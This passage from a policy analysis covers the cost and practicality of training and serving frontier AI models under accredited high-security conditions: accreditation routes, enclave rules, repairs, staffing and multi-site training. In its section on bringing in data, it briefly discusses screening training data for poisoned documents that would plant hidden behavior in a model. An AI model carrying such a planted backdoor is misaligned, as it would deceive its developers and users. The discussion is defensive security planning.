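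Section 6601 of the act addresses theft more directly. Lawfare reports that it has the NSA's AI Security Center write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. Guidance from people who know how such states operate would be valuable to labs even if following it didn't earn them an approval. If the guidance included tests that an outside assessor could repeat, private accreditation would become much more credible.

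The White House has taken a voluntary approach. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December they agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

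| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

None of these commitments mentions stolen weights, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company could meet the January deadline with standards that omit its rented clusters. SpaceX, which rents Colossus to Anthropic, signed, but none of the six leading neoclouds did.

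A lab that is already hiring an auditor could also have the auditor assess the security of its model weights, inspect the landlord's data hall and report to the board committee. This would cost much less than a new accreditation and would give the lab an outside opinion on a site that its own security chief had approved.

### A decision for a neocloud with one frontier customer

Suppose an American neocloud with no facility clearance is designing a data hall for one customer, a frontier lab. The lab wants protection against a foreign intelligence service's routine operations, so it needs SL4.

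The neocloud should first ask whether the lab has a classified contract that needs this cluster. If it does, and the lab already has a facility clearance, the lab could sponsor the neocloud. But that sponsorship would be for the classified work, which is probably a small part of what the cluster does. The lab could do that part in AWS Secret Cloud for Industry and leave the main hall unclassified. Classifying the whole hall would impose restrictions on staff and release for the sake of one contract.

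Without such a contract, a company cannot get an IL6 region. Even with a sponsor, approval would come late. Suppose the sponsor applied in January 2027 and the clearance took 197 days. Authorization would then start in mid-July 2027 and take another 18 to 24 months, finishing between January and July 2029. Anthropic's lease on Colossus ends in May 2029, so a customer with a similar lease might leave before the approval came.

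FedRAMP High is affordable, but the lab cannot sponsor the application because it is not a federal agency, and certification would support only the provider's part of SL3. The neocloud should apply if an agency wants to use its GPUs, or if the lab sells to agencies and needs a certified supplier. In that case, it has until June 11, 2027 to enter the existing process.

The neocloud should make private accreditation its main plan, whether or not it also applies for government accreditation. It can follow the SL5 Standard's requirements for features that would be hard to add later, such as the walls, cable entrances and space for shielded racks. The lab and the neocloud should agree in the lease on SL4's output limits, on staff screening and on who may touch the servers. Former government accreditors who report to the lab's board should approve the hall before any model weights arrive.

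A data hall designed around one lab's security rules may be worth less to the next tenant, so the neocloud should ask the lab to pay for the unusual features or sign a lease long enough to cover their cost.

A neocloud or AI lab can keep the classified route open at modest cost by putting the data hall in an American subsidiary, checking its loans and investors against the questions on form SF 328, and hiring a US citizen who could later serve as facility security officer. It should not promise investors that the hall will become a SCIF, because without a sponsor it has no accrediting official to approve the plans before construction.

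## Running frontier training under accredited conditions

Government clouds have held classified files for more than a decade, but no lab is known to have trained a frontier model inside one. Such a run would probably need more hardware than the accredited regions have today. Engineers would also have to give up habits they rely on daily, such as logging in to a machine to see what went wrong.

### Accredited capacity and frontier clusters

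Nobody appears to have published a count of the GPUs now running in accredited regions, so the best guide is what Amazon has said it will build. In November 2025, Amazon said it would break ground in 2026 on its planned government expansion of up to $50 billion and nearly 1.3 gigawatts. No announcement of a finished hall had appeared by early December 2026, though Amazon might not advertise a classified one.

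In the meantime, Amazon has announced services and incentives, including Secret Cloud for Industry. PYMNTS's *AWS Spending Billions on Public Cloud and AI Efforts* (2026) also describes a $1 billion program to cover intelligence agencies' costs of moving to the cloud. The agencies still run many workloads on their own premises, 12 years after Amazon opened its first Top Secret region.

In August 2026, Amazon and NVIDIA said they planned to provide 100,000 GPUs for work at IL6 and above, which is the clearest figure for classified AI hardware. They gave no opening date. Amazon expects to add 20 times as many NVIDIA GPUs (2 million) across its whole business in 2027 and 2028.

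The table compares these plans with the largest sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which counts only the power available to computing equipment.

| Site or plan | Status | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's government expansion | Planned | Nearly 1,300 MW across GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions |
| Amazon and NVIDIA, IL6 and above | Planned | 100,000 GPUs, or about 200 MW at an assumed 2 kilowatts each |
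| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | Running | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | Running | 946 MW |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | Running | 824 MW |

On another page, Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, which would make it the largest. By either figure, Amazon's whole expansion would be about as big as one leading commercial site, but the company will divide it among three security levels.

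An agency could train a capable model on 100,000 GPUs. The largest known site in September 2024 had the computing power of 100,000 H100s, and newer chips are faster. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected in November 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. Amazon's 100,000 GPUs would match that only if each had the computing power of 25 H100s.

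Approval times make it harder to catch up. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Authorizing a classified system can take another 18 to 24 months. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, a site that matches the record when construction ends will have about a sixth of the new record after an 18-month wait, and about an eleventh after 24 months.

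### Bringing in data and code

Under the SL5 Standard, all outside data first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the lab's systems. Software screens the data for attacks on the model, such as poisoned documents that would teach it a hidden behavior. People then review what the software flags.

Training data is much harder to review than to store. A text dataset of 15 trillion tokens takes up roughly 70 terabytes, which fits on a few large drives. But if the software flagged just one token in 10,000, reviewers would have more than a billion words to read, or nearly 40 years of full-time work for one person. Thiergart and colleagues therefore let a lab review a sample. They also admit that the best available detectors are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker, so they have the lab record which detector version screened each batch so that it can scan the data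 again when detectors improve.

A Weight Enclave runs only signed code. This rule suits a stable training program, but it conflicts with a common way of training models to write software, in which the model attempts programming tasks, producing new, unsigned code each time, and the lab rewards programs that work.

The lab could run these programs on confined machines outside the enclave, but sending each one out would use up part of the enclave's outgoing data limit. If the model writes 10 million programs of 10 kilobytes each, they would total 100 gigabytes, which is two years' allowance under RAND's SL4 limit for a model with 1 terabyte of weights. Compression would reduce that total. The lab could also put sealed test machines inside the enclave, but this would require an exception to the signed-code rule. The lab needs to choose between these options before it installs the hardware that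 enforces the limit.

### Debugging without free access to the weights

If the error rate of a training run jumps on an ordinary cluster, an engineer can log in, look at the numbers inside the model and try a fix within minutes. In a Weight Enclave, she would have only the diagnostic tools that the lab had signed in advance, and any new test would have to go through review.

If each review took four hours and she needed five attempts, the run would stop for 20 hours. Anthropic's rent for Colossus works out at about $1.7 million an hour, so a stop that long at that rate would waste about $34 million. The loss would often be smaller, because the lab could return to a copy saved before the jump or give the machines another job while it waited.

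A lab can prepare for this by signing a broad set of diagnostic tools early and keeping reviewers on duty overnight. It can also reproduce faults on a smaller model outside the enclave, where the rules are looser. But some faults appear only at full scale, and the engineer would have to diagnose those in the protected run.

### Replacing failed parts

Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a training run on 16,384 GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times over 54 days. It traced about 78% of the stops, or about six a day, to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 37 hardware-related stops a day.

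Software handled nearly all of Meta's interruptions and could do the same inside an enclave, but someone would still have to replace the broken parts. If half of the 37 daily faults needed a technician for two hours, the cluster would need 37 hours of repair work a day. Under the SL5 Standard's escort and two-person rules, one pair of escorts can supervise at most 24 hours of visits a day. The lab would therefore need two pairs on duty at all times, which would take about 17 full-time employees.

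Seventeen escorts at an assumed $300,000 each would cost about $5 million a year, the same as three hours of rent on Colossus. Hiring too few would cost far more if it delayed repairs. If each fault put an eight-GPU server out of use and the repair took a week to arrange, about 1,000 GPUs, or 1% of the cluster, would be idle at any time. On Colossus, a larger site, 1% of the rent is $150 million a year.

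These figures are rough. Meta's chips are now old, and many newer systems link 72 GPUs in a rack, so one fault may affect more GPUs.

Failed drives need their own rule because they may still hold readable pieces of a saved model. A lab that lets no drives leave has to destroy failed ones on site, and may lose the right to a free replacement if the manufacturer wants the broken drive back. The same policy for GPUs would make it harder for the chip maker to find out why they failed.

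### One enclave, one site

New hardware in an enclave also needs its own checks. Thiergart and colleagues would have the lab test a sample of new AI chips to confirm that the host computer cannot read their protected memory and that the chips reject unsigned code. The lab would also inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays before using them.

Expanding beyond one building is a bigger problem. Each Weight Enclave must stay in a "single physical facility", which, read strictly, means one building. The draft also has rules for protected cables between buildings, so a lab might argue that a guarded campus counts as one facility. The lab should settle this before designing the site, because the largest AI data centers are often campuses. Epoch generally counts buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one data center.

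Enclaves can exchange large files only on encrypted drives, so a thief cannot copy the weights over a fast link between sites. But the same rule prevents the lab from training across sites in the usual way.

In ordinary training, groups of GPUs work on different data and then combine their adjustments to the model. If they combined adjustments every ten seconds, they would do so 8,640 times a day. Sending a 1-terabyte set of adjustments through a link limited to 50 gigabytes a year would take 20 years. A courier could carry far more than a terabyte, but might arrive only once a day.

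Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, reinforcement learning in which sites exchange their adjustments on physical drives every day. Each site would work for long periods without the others' results, so the lab would have to test whether this made the final model worse. The task force lists as an open question whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by the strongest states, and it may relax the rule if it concludes that they can.

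The rule would also limit how labs use small sites. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers as massive gigawatt projects lag* that both companies have been looking for 20- to 30-megawatt sites while they wait for larger ones. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, a 30-megawatt site holds about 15,000 GPUs. Seven such sites would roughly equal Amazon's planned classified capacity, but under the SL5 Standard they could not train one model together in the usual way. They would be more useful for running finished models.

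### Employing foreign researchers

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) cites an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, based on where they earned their undergraduate degrees. Some are now US citizens and could apply for a clearance. An IL6 region would have to exclude nearly all the others.

The SL5 Standard is less restrictive about foreign staff, but Thiergart and colleagues have not worked out how to screen them to an equivalent standard. They also list as an open question whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring they want. The question matters because so many AI researchers work in California.

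Sella Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work in a lab does not need direct access to the full model's weights, so the strictest rules would affect only small groups. He is probably right if the lab wants to protect only the weights. But the SL5 Standard also protects research methods, and Thiergart (2025) points out in the talk *Security* that a valuable method may be only a few lines of code. A limit on outgoing data cannot stop someone from memorizing those lines.

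Protecting methods therefore means restricting most of the people who know them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues warn in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that defending such knowledge against the most capable states could require isolated workplaces and limits on remote work, travel and communication. They leave each organization to decide which insights justify these restrictions. A lab with many foreign researchers could start by protecting the weights and a short list of its most valuable methods, so most of its staff could keep working normally.

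Researchers would not all have to move to the data center, because the protected network can reach offices in cities such as San Francisco. This partly answers an objection from the policy researcher Dean Ball, who told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Engineers might still object to working in a room without phones or wireless devices.

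### Serving a finished model is easier

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 site that only runs finished models. The design divides the site into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would remove functions the system doesn't need and prove mathematically that its most important components and the rules for passing data between the parts work as intended.

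Accredited conditions are practical for running a finished model because it changes so little. The weights go in once and never need to come out, the software can stay fixed long enough for someone to verify it, and the answers are small compared with the weights. During training, however, the lab constantly changes the weights, saves copies of them, and brings in new data and code. Each of these activities needs an opening in the defenses or an exception to the rules.

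RAND says that its design can use proven technology and that work could start now. It recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so a site is unlikely to be finished soon. RAND acknowledges that fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for most purposes, and it recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

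A public chatbot would be a poor fit. Nevo told AI Frontiers in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could use the connection to extract its weights. A site that runs a model for a few vetted agencies can restrict what comes in and how much data goes out.

Labs already send finished models to separate sites. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) reports that customers can now run Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in their own data centers. Each site is another target for thieves, and even a secure inference site does not protect the copies that remain on the training cluster. If the lab discovers after training that a model would be dangerous if stolen, it has to move the model and then find and erase every other copy.

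### The cost in money and speed

No public estimate separates the extra cost of SL5 from the cost of an ordinary AI data center. The estimates below have very different bases, and the last three are illustrations that use the figures above.

| Item | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's government expansion | Up to $50 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt | Amazon's announced maximum; includes everything, not just security |
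| Government-owned SL5 sites | Tens of billions of dollars | Nevo's estimate, with no breakdown |
| Escorts for repairs | $5 million a year | 17 people at an assumed $300,000 each |
| 1% of a cluster idle while it waits for repairs | $150 million a year | Rent for Colossus |
| Training that takes 10% more machine time | $1.5 billion a year | Rent for Colossus |

Lost machine time costs much more than security staff, so a lab should judge a security measure mainly by how often it would stop or slow the cluster. For example, a thicker wall is a one-time expense that doesn't delay later work, while a slow code review can delay every experiment.

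The strongest case that these conditions would slow research too much comes partly from the SL5 Task Force itself. Thiergart, who leads it with Philip Reiner, said in her 2025 talk that government clearances are too slow for the AI industry, that government-style restrictions on sharing information would reduce productivity too much, and that engineers would not move to the desert. She wants labs to adapt government practices and invent replacements where they don't fit.

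The task force recommends preparing early, so that a lab can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo similarly argues that developing the tools in advance does not by itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to use them until a model becomes important enough. This argument is convincing for walls, cable routes and chip features, which are hard to add later and barely affect researchers. Somebody still has to pay for them, perhaps years before they are needed.

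Preparing early does less to reduce the slowdown after the switch. A lab would probably switch as it approached automated AI research, when each lost week might hurt its lead most. Thiergart replies that theft and sabotage would also do the most harm then, and that a lab sabotaged at that point might never catch up.

Automation could make the restrictions easier to bear. AI models don't need to relocate or commute to a sealed office, and many of their experiments can run outside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a protected model could send out short experiment plans for less capable models to carry out, which would save outgoing capacity. But the plans would have to be good enough for a weaker model to follow, and experiments on the protected weights would still have to run inside the enclave.

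Six months is plausible only for a lab that already has the building, the chips and the vetted staff, and has practiced working under the rules. A lab could best prepare by training a smaller model from start to finish in the enclave and recording every hour lost to code review, data screening and repairs. No lab appears to have published such a trial. If the model took 10% longer to train than on an ordinary cluster, many labs might accept the delay for their most important runs. If it took twice as long, they would probably put off the switch until it was too late, and the task force would need to redesign the slowest steps first.
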